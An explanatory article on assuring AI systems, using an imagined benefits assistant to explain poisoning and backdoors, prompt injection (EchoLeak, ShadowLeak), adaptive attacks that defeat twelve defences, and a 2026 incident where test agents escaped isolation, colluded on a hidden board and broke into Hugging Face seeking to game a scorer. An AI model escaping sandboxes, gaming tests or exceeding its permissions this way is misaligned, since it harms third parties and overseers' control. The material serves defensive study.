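# Security and trustworthiness assurance for AI application systems

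## What is an AI application system, and what does it mean to assure one?

An AI application system is a working product or service that contains an AI model, together with the hardware and software that run it, the data and tools it draws on, and the people who use it. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and a self-driving car. Security and trustworthiness assurance is the work of giving people good reasons to rely on such a system, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. It combines two older fields. Engineers of aircraft controls and nuclear plants have long had to justify their systems before putting them into operation, and computer security specialists have long studied what a determined attacker can do. AI adds a component whose inner workings neither group can fully explain.

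An imaginary public benefits office runs an AI assistant. Applicants upload pay slips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters. The assistant extracts the relevant facts, queries the office's case database, and writes and sends letters that grant, refuse or reclaim money. It runs on a general-purpose language model that the office rents from an outside provider. Such a model is trained on very large amounts of text and produces new text. Caseworkers supervise the assistant and can step in.

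### The layers and the boundary

| Layer | What it is | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, memory, physical devices | The provider's graphics processors, the office's servers |
| Host software | Operating systems, web servers, storage and network code | The upload portal and everything beneath it |
| Machine-learning framework | The code library that loads a model and carries out its calculations | The provider's software for running the model |
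| Model | The learned numbers that turn an input into an output | The rented language model |
| Data | Training data, stored records, current inputs | Case files, benefit rules, applicants' documents |
| Connected tools | Programs the model can call | The database query and the letter-sending function |
| Users | Everyone who feeds, operates or depends on the system | Applicants, caseworkers, administrators |

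Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Security*, divide the layers differently, into data, framework, algorithm, model and operation, and note that a weakness in any of them can cause a security problem. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) offers some evidence that problems do occur across these layers. It sorts the security issues that developers had reported in AI projects into 32 kinds under four themes: system and software, external tools, model, and data. It counts 945 issues under system and software alone, but 325 of them were compatibility problems, such as a crash on an unfamiliar file type, which many security engineers would call plain bugs. Another 229 concerned code execution and 182 concerned deployment and infrastructure, which are familiar problems in any software.

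A problem in one layer can also spread to others. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, describes how a compromised software update can distort perception, then decisions, then movement. In the benefits office, a corrupted case file could cause an error in the model's output, which could then reach someone in a letter.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the definitions that much of the field still uses. A system is an entity that interacts with other entities, which make up its environment, and the boundary is where the system meets that environment. Each component is itself a system, so an assessor can draw the boundary at many levels. *AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, meaning models that can take actions. The thing under assurance may be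 a bare model or an agent with its own guardrails. Once engineers wrap another layer of checks around it, the whole assembly may become the thing under assurance one level up.

What an assessor can find depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns against drawing it too tightly. It observes that hazards lie in the environment, so nobody can judge the safety of a mechanism without saying where it will operate. The paper cites American aviation, where the regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The provider of the benefits office's model can show that it developed the model with care, but not that the office's letters will be right, because it doesn't know the office's rules, its applicants or how the letters can affect them.

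### Security, safety, trustworthiness and assurance

Security is a system's ability to keep its required properties under deliberate attack. Avižienis and colleagues break it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the assistant, this means outsiders cannot read the doctors' letters, nobody without authority can alter a case file, and the service stays up for the people entitled to use it. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether an accident or an attack causes it. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) defines safety as preventing harm from the system and security as preventing harm to it.

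The assistant can have either security or safety without the other. If no attacker could ever get in, but the model mistook irregular wages for undeclared income and the assistant demanded repayment from families who owed nothing, the system would be secure but unsafe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts a similar case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The national data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system in the process. Many families ran up heavy debts and had to sell their homes or cars. The harm required no attacker; in Dobbe's diagnosis, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not model how a false accusation would affect a household.

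Dobbe also adopts the lesson from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An assistant that applies a wrong income rule identically every time is highly reliable but unsafe. If an assistant can't complete a third of its cases and passes them to a caseworker, it isn't highly reliable, but it may still be quite safe.

In the opposite case, an attacker floods the upload portal and takes the assistant offline for a morning. Caseworkers switch to paper and the letters go out a day late. Security has failed because the service was unavailable, but nobody has suffered unacceptable harm. Such cases become rarer as a system gains more control over money and private records, because most successful attacks on it would hurt someone.

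Trustworthiness is the degree to which people can show that a system meets justified expectations, including those about security, safety, reliability and privacy. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions. One concerns behaviour "demonstrably compliant with its stated requirements", and another concerns being worthy of trust to fulfil whatever critical requirements may be needed. These definitions differ when a necessary requirement has not been stated. If the benefits office never wrote down that a person must review every repayment demand, its assistant could comply with every stated requirement and still deserve no trust. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) therefore calls for requirements to be complete, consistent and correct, as well as met.

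Assurance is the process of giving justified reasons to believe a stated claim about a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on US Department of Defense principles, uses the word for the reasons themselves, meaning grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its lifecycle. Both scope and lifecycle matter in the example, because evidence about housing benefit does not apply to disability benefit, and evidence about last year's model may no longer apply after the provider's next update.

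A system may also be safe and secure without anyone having grounds for saying so. It then lacks both assurance and trustworthiness, since trustworthiness depends on what people can show. Conversely, people may have good evidence that a system works, but the evidence may not cover the inputs it later receives. For example, the office might test the assistant honestly on a thousand typed documents, conclude that it reads them well, and then receive photographs of handwritten ones.

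*Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* (Ekeh, 2026) uses public documentation to assess eight language-model systems against lists of functional and security requirements. Three met more than 60% of the functional requirements, but all eight met less than 40% of the security requirements. When Ekeh repeated the assessment with recommended security controls in place, all eight rose above 60%. The scores measure how many requirements a design covers, but documentation alone cannot show whether the controls would stop an attacker.

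### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, so translators into English have to choose how to render it. Wu's *网络空间内生安全* (2022) sets out a Chinese school of thought that seeks security from a system's own structure, and the English version translates the single *anquan* in the title as "Safety and Security". The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, uses "safety" in its title and "safety and security risks" in a heading. The same ambiguity affects translation into Chinese. *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024) is the official Chinese version of guidelines on developing secure AI systems from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, but a Chinese reader could just as well take the title to mean *safe* AI systems.

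Xingyu Zhao, of Wuhan University, thinks that using *anquan* for both safety and security does practical damage. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) imagines a self-driving car whose makers claim to have a mitigation for every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could install one that changes how the car perceives the road, so a security threat would defeat the safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough and never request a threat model, which describes who might attack and how. Zhao proposes a separate word for security, 安保 (*anbao*), in new research and engineering documents. Laws and published standards would keep their current names, which Zhao accepts are too entrenched to change quickly.

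English usage is also inconsistent. Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* counts preventing misuse as safety, while *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (NVIDIA, 2025) counts it as security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which Zhao cites to show that the two words imply different missions. When comparing national frameworks, it is therefore better to classify a clause by the evidence it requires than by its label. Hazard analyses and failure rates indicate safety, while threat models and access controls indicate security.

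### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors, faults, and vulnerabilities. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. A vulnerability is an internal fault that allows something outside the system to do harm.

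Suppose the developers of the benefits office's assistant let it send letters without checking the sums in them. This is both a fault and a vulnerability, and it may lie dormant for months. Then an applicant uploads a document with hidden text that makes the model follow the applicant's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The hidden text is an external fault. The model produces a false figure, which is an error in the assistant's working record. The service fails when it sends a letter awarding the wrong amount. If a caseworker had spotted the figure first, the error would have ended there, as many errors do. The same chain could start with the model misreading a blurred pay slip, so some checks protect against both accidents and attacks.

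A service can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification describes the job badly. This is a major concern for AI, where the job is often something like "write a clear and fair letter".

Engineers can respond at different points in the chain. They can avoid faults by preventing them during development and by finding and removing any that still occur. They can tolerate faults by arranging the system so that a fault does not become a failure, for example by checking every sum before a letter leaves. Or they can recover after a failure by restoring correct service and repairing the damage. For the office, that might mean recalling the letter, correcting the payment and reopening the case. Recovery has limits, as it did for the Dutch families who had already sold their homes.

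Learned models make avoidance hard because nobody can read a large language model line by line and work out what it will do, as developers can with conventional code. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that further training can never fully fix such models because they contain huge numbers of rare defects. If they are right, systems that use these models have to rely mostly on tolerance and recovery.

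### Guarding the model or trusting it

This leads to a disagreement about where assurance should come from. On the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI component as little as they can. They treat it as a black box and surround it with guards, which are separate and usually simpler components that check or limit what it does. The case for the whole system then rests mainly on the guards. On the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance of the AI component itself through training, testing and alignment (the effort to make a model's behaviour match human intentions). Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach "safe use of AI" and the second "safe AI", and they firmly favour the first.

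They see the two as parts of a continuum, however, and a system's place on it depends mainly on its ratio of conventional engineering to AI. Near one end, AI handles perception in a car full of traditional engineering, and guards fit in naturally. Further along are systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, where developers can list the hazards and work out how much dependability each one requires. Then come products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model. At the far end is a generic model with a set of prompts and the ability to act, which people use for programming, research or correspondence. The more of the system is AI, the more its builders tend to trust the model, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong way round. In their 2024 paper, they complained that the corporate and national frameworks they had examined relied on adjusting the model itself,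 which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

They argue from engineering experience, not experiments, and concede the main difficulty, which is that a guard must be able to recognize wrong outputs. At the far end of the continuum, correctness is hard to specify, and the checker will often need to be an AI with its own defects. They also call internal tuning of models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. So the disagreement is mainly about how much of the case for the system should depend on the model, rather than whether to improve the model.

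Practice varies, judging by the interviews with practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). One practitioner in financial analytics treated AI "as a junior developer" and had several models check one another's work. Another considered evaluation the core of trustworthy AI and wanted it to catch agents that cheat by hard-coding the expected test answers. A third, who was helping to write a standard for AI in cars, thought the main problem was that assurance methods lagged behind the technology.

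The benefits assistant fits more than one point on the continuum. It is a generic model that can act and handles correspondence, which puts it at the far end. But the office has a definite purpose and can list its hazards, as the builders of a logistics system can. Some of its guards could be ordinary software. A program can compare the sum in a letter with the sum in the database, confirm that the address belongs to the applicant, and hold every repayment demand until a caseworker approves it. No such program can check whether the letter explains a refusal accurately, so the office has to rely on the model, a second model, or a person with time to read the letter.

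## What security problems have been found in these systems?

The guards the benefits office needs depend on how someone might attack its assistant. Researchers in endogenous security, a Chinese school set out in Wu's 2022 book, sort security problems into two groups. Common problems come from the ordinary software and hardware beneath the model, and any information system can have them. An example is a flaw in the upload portal that lets an outsider run programs on the office's server. Individual problems come from the learning algorithm and are specific to that technology. For example, the model might misread a pay slip because someone altered a few pixels.

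AI systems have many ordinary software vulnerabilities. In 2021 the Chinese security company 360 examined seven machine-learning frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, and found more than 150 vulnerabilities. Attackers can exploit such flaws without knowing anything about AI, and engineers can usually patch them.

Individual problems are harder to repair. The school blames them on three "inabilities" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Non-interpretability means that nobody can follow how a model turns its training data into rules, so faults are hard to locate. Non-recognizability means that a model can't check whether its output is correct or fair, and the output reflects whatever data the model learned from. The third is that models extend patterns from familiar data but perform poorly in situations unlike any in that data. The school's researchers call this both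 "non-identifiability" and "non-inferability", even within a single paper, though only the second name fits their explanation. Wu (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction*, still uses the division, asking for research on "individual or systemic" security challenges in AI.

Other Chinese researchers define endogenous problems differently. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies problems by what triggers them. Of 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, it attributes 255 to the model itself, with no attacker involved, as when the model invents facts, and 268 to someone triggering the problem on purpose. It calls the first group 内生安全, the same Chinese term that the school uses for endogenous security. The school counts backdoors as endogenous, but Jia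 and colleagues' definition excludes them because an attacker has to plant them. The cases came from research papers, incident databases and public reports, which tend to cover problems that somebody thought worth reporting, so the near-even split is weak evidence of how often each kind occurs.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker needs to control only the input to use an adversarial example. A model learns its categories from a finite set of examples, and a small, well-chosen change can push an input across the line between two categories even if a person would see no difference. This is a loss of integrity because the system gives a wrong answer. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

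An attacker who knows a model's internals can calculate the change, but one who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has to search for it, or develop it on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. In the benefits office, such a change to a scanned pay slip could make the model read a lower wage than a caseworker would see.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls some of the material that a model learns from or later consults. The attack works because developers gather far more text from the public web than anyone could check, and training gives a model no independent way to reject a false example. Poisoning may make the model worse in general or only on a chosen subject. It can also affect the documents a model consults. If someone added a false income rule to the folder of benefit rules, the assistant could apply it without any change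 to the model.

Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

Earlier research on poisoning had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's data would be an enormous amount of text, which suggested that bigger models were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on large language models (LLMs) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, which made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The amount of clean text grew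 with model size, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They ran every set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The team measured the effect by how unpredictable the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on its scale meant noticeably degraded text, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

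In smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In one, a trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

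So an attacker's task may not get harder as training sets grow, and large models may be no safer from this attack than small ones. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and of limited use to most attackers. The largest model tested was also small by commercial standards, and the main experiment ended before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training set. The benefits office can't check any of this for its rented model, because only the provider knows what went into it.

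### Data extraction

Some attackers can learn about a model's training data just by asking the model questions, because it retains traces of the data that affect its answers. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several of these attacks by their aim. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, and reconstruction recovers the data itself. Property inference reveals facts about the whole set, such as the share of people in it with some sensitive characteristic. If the benefits office fine-tuned a model on old disability claims, merely confirming that a named person's file was among them would disclose something about that person's health.

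Model extraction targets the model instead of the data. Attackers cannot obtain an exact copy through queries, and even a guaranteed functional equivalent is computationally infeasible in general, but they can often build a substitute that performs about as well. The owner loses a trade secret, and the attacker can use the substitute to prepare adversarial examples in private, so extraction is often a step towards another attack.

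### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, the attacker controls text that the model reads. The attacker may type it directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in a document, email or web page that the system later retrieves. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these attacks to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form is run as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but ordinary language has no fixed structure that would let them enforce that separation.

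What the attacker can gain depends on what the system can access. Suppose a landlord adds invisible text to a tenancy agreement file, with an instruction to retrieve details of other tenants' cases. An applicant who doesn't know about the text uploads the file to the benefits office. The office's assistant extracts the text and passes it to the model along with the office's own instructions. The model treats the landlord's text as one more instruction and queries the case database, which returns the details because the assistant has permission to read every file. The details then go into the confirmation letter that the office routinely sends to landlords.

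The database and the letter-sending function worked as designed, and nobody stole a password or broke into a server. If the assistant could have opened only the applicant's own file, the landlord's passage could still have misled the model, but it would have had no other tenants' details to leak.

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. They called it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal documents, follow the instructions in it, and send confidential material to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the flaw to the mixing of outside and internal content in a single prompt. The attack also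 got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions.

Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft said it knew of no customers attacked through the flaw. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

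Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product. This seems too strong, since the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes a close predecessor in the same product, a flaw found in February 2024 and fixed that July. It let an attacker use a malicious email to gather sensitive data but, unlike EchoLeak, required the user to click on a link.

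OpenAI also had a flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. It affected users who had connected the feature to their Gmail accounts. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have noticed the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

### Tools, credentials and suppliers

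Tools allow an agent to act on a bad instruction. An attacker can misuse a tool indirectly by influencing an agent that has permission to use it, and the tool's own checks show only that the request came from a legitimate account. In the benefits office, the letter-sending function has no way to distinguish a request that began with a caseworker from one that began with a landlord. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, increase the damage. An agent that inherits an administrator's access puts everything the administrator can reach at risk, including money, private records and other systems.

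A compromised supplier gives the attacker control of something the builder installs, such as a software library, a tool or a model. Builders install these because they trust the source, and few inspect them closely. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter* reports that the copy had spent 18 hours at the top of the platform's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads. Its accompanying code installed a program that steals data from Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the copy after HiddenLayer's report. The number of victims is unclear, since a download does not show that anyone ran the code. In the school's terms this was a common problem, because the harmful part was conventional software and the model served only to attract downloads.

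### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Two months later, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without any human ordering them to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

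Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

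Human decisions contributed too. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and the company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had also seen earlier signs. One team noticed message-board activity in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff investigated a security alert on June 27 and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

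The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also reached other outside parties' systems and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still checking at the time whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

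Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed major training runs and strengthened the isolation of its test environments. It also began to require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training by reward).

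The evidence on the agents' behaviour is unusually good for an incident of this kind, because outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. They relied heavily on other AI agents for this analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The compromise of OpenAI's research cluster was outside the scope of their investigation, so the public has mainly OpenAI's account of that part.

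The break-in also combined both of the school's groups. The agents got in through ordinary software flaws, which are common problems. They were willing to use those flaws against a company unrelated to their task because of how the models had learned to behave.

### How well the three inabilities explain the attacks

Non-inferability explains adversarial examples fairly well, since these are inputs of a kind that the model's training covered poorly. Non-recognizability fits poisoning, because a model with no independent standard of truth will learn a planted falsehood as readily as a fact. Non-interpretability explains why a backdoor is hard to find, but not how it got into the model. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) likewise claim only that opacity limits developers' and auditors' ability to detect and mitigate attacks.

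Opacity explains data extraction less well. The first model-stealing attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe worked on decision trees and logistic regression as well as on neural networks. A small decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that a person can read from top to bottom, so opacity can't be what makes a model possible to copy. The model's answers give an attacker enough information to copy it.

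The shared channel for instructions and data explains prompt injection more directly than any of the inabilities does. The school defines non-recognizability as a failure to judge outputs. A defender could extend it to include a model's failure to recognise that a landlord has no authority over it, but the term would then cover almost any mistake a model makes. Tool misuse and the success of the fake OpenAI model can be explained without a theory of deep learning, since tool misuse often results from excessive permissions and the fake model succeeded because people trusted its apparent source.

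The break-in at Hugging Face poses another problem for the school. METR and OpenAI both quote agents that noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised or outside their task, and some of those agents joined in anyway. The agents that joined in had recognised what was wrong with their conduct but lacked a strong enough disposition to stop, which is not on the school's list.

The inabilities therefore explain why individual problems are hard to find and remove better than they explain why attacks succeed. The school uses that explanation as part of its argument for running several differently built models side by side.

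### NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's list

Vassilev and colleagues group attacks first by the attacker's goal, which may be to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They then group them by what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the model, or only the queries. The same technique can serve several goals. Indirect prompt injection is listed under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker could use it to disable the benefits assistant, falsify its letters or steal its files.

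OWASP (2025), an open community of software security specialists, published a list of the ten most critical risks for "agentic" applications, those built on AI agents. It starts from what can go wrong in an agent. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives all ten headings, which match NIST's categories only roughly:

| Problem | NIST category | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Evasion | None of its own |
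| Poisoning and backdoors | Data, model, targeted and backdoor poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Data extraction | Membership inference, data extraction, model extraction and others | None of its own |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Misuse of tools and credentials | Compromising connected resources | Tool Misuse and Exploitation; Identity and Privilege Abuse; Unexpected Code Execution |
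| Compromised suppliers | Supply chain attacks | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Problems between agents | None of its own | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; Cascading Failures |
| Misplaced human trust | None of its own | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| Agents that go astray | None of its own | Rogue Agents |

NIST's taxonomy is stronger on attacks against the model, while OWASP's list is stronger on problems that arise when a model can use tools and interact with other agents. The gaps in OWASP's list are partly deliberate, since OWASP maintains a separate list for language model applications in general. NIST's taxonomy is based on a review of the research literature, which includes many attacks that nobody has used outside a laboratory. OWASP's list draws on more than 100 contributors, including companies that sell AI security products and so have a commercial interest in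 the subject.

OWASP's list also covers harm without an attacker. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links the list to several incidents from 2025, including EchoLeak and a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database when nobody was supposed to change the software. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that occur without an adversary, so a benefits office that used it alone could prepare for the dishonest landlord and still overlook an assistant that deletes case files by mistake.

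The break-in at Hugging Face fits best under Rogue Agents. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks on AI systems, so it has no obvious category for this incident, in which AI agents were the attackers.

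## How well do defences in and around the model hold up?

The benefits office could try to stop the landlord's hidden text with better instructions to the model or a filter, and the provider could train the model to ignore such text. Developers use the same methods against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In prompt injection, the user is usually a victim rather than the attacker.

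### How each defence should work

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The office's assistant could mark off a tenancy agreement and then repeat that the task is to find the rent. But nothing enforces the markers, which reach the model through the same channel as the landlord's text. They can only make the model more likely to follow the right instructions.

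In defensive training, the developer shows the model many known attacks with the correct responses and adjusts the model until it gives those responses. The developer hopes the model will then also resist new attacks.

A filter is a separate model, often a much smaller one, that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The system blocks whatever the filter flags. The office could add this type of guard without access to the inside of its rented model. Some other guards rely on a hidden test. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If that model doesn't return the key, the document has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the document probably caused them.

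Checks on training data are meant to catch poisoning before the model learns from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents, but as general data cleaning, not as a defence against poisoning. Such checks would have to be very thorough, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents. If an attacker planted 1,000 and a check removed 70% of them, the remaining 300 would still have been enough in those experiments. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that later attacks have broken many published defences against poisoning and backdoors.

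### Why old attacks overstate protection

Developers often test a defence on a published collection of attacks that worked against earlier models. Nobody designed those attacks to get past the new defence, and its developers may have used similar ones to build it. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can change the text and try again.

Nasr and colleagues show how misleading a fixed test can be. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters planted instructions while carrying out simulated office tasks. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, but an automated attacker that could revise its text succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. A company could therefore have put a useless filter in front of GPT-5 Mini, run only the standard attack, and reported an attack success rate of zero.

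Researchers who work on adversarial images learned this lesson years ago, after simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think language models are now tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago. In their view, no evaluation can prove a defence robust, and the most evaluators can show is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

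### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences in this way in October 2025. Each attack repeated a loop of proposing some text, scoring the defended system's response and using the best attempts to write better ones. In some tests, a program used the model's internals to calculate changes to the text. In others, a language model learned to write attacks through reinforcement learning, or revised the best past attempts in a search of up to 800 queries per scenario. People also wrote attacks by hand. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because it was testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

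Defences that rely on prompting did very badly. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Emphasising the user's task helped little when an attacker could present the malicious task as a necessary part of it. A third defence, RPO, uses a prompt that software has optimised to block known jailbreaks, but attacks against it succeeded 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method.

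Defensive training did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under the search. Attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ, which also targets prompt injection, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. The attacks on the injection defences often imitated instructions from the system's operator. Work on images suggests that generating new attacks against the model throughout its training is a partial remedy, but it protects only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

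Three of the four filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) let through more than 90% of attacks when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the underlying model. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. PIGuard already had this problem, reducing the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. PromptGuard, which stopped very few attacks, barely affected Gemini's usefulness.

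The hidden tests were little more effective. The search bypassed MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no description of how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had one. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning bypassed Data Sentinel in every case.

The human part of the study was a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, covering five of the defences. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text. According to the paper, they beat every challenge, but it also lists the share of successful submissions as 0.0% for a few, so the claim must rest on rounding or a different count. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Three people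 tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

The success rate per submission was much lower, and by this measure the defences had more mixed results. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Participants differed in skill and chose how much effort to spend on each challenge, so the higher share doesn't show that Spotlighting made attacks easier.

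The study leaves little reason to trust a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test. But its own success rate of over 90% against most defences depends partly on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini behind the same defences, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. The team believes a larger budget would raise those figures but didn't test this. The study also left out a different kind of defence, which limits what a deceived model can do by settling an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because most of the study's attacks would have failed against it by design.

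### How attempts add up

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

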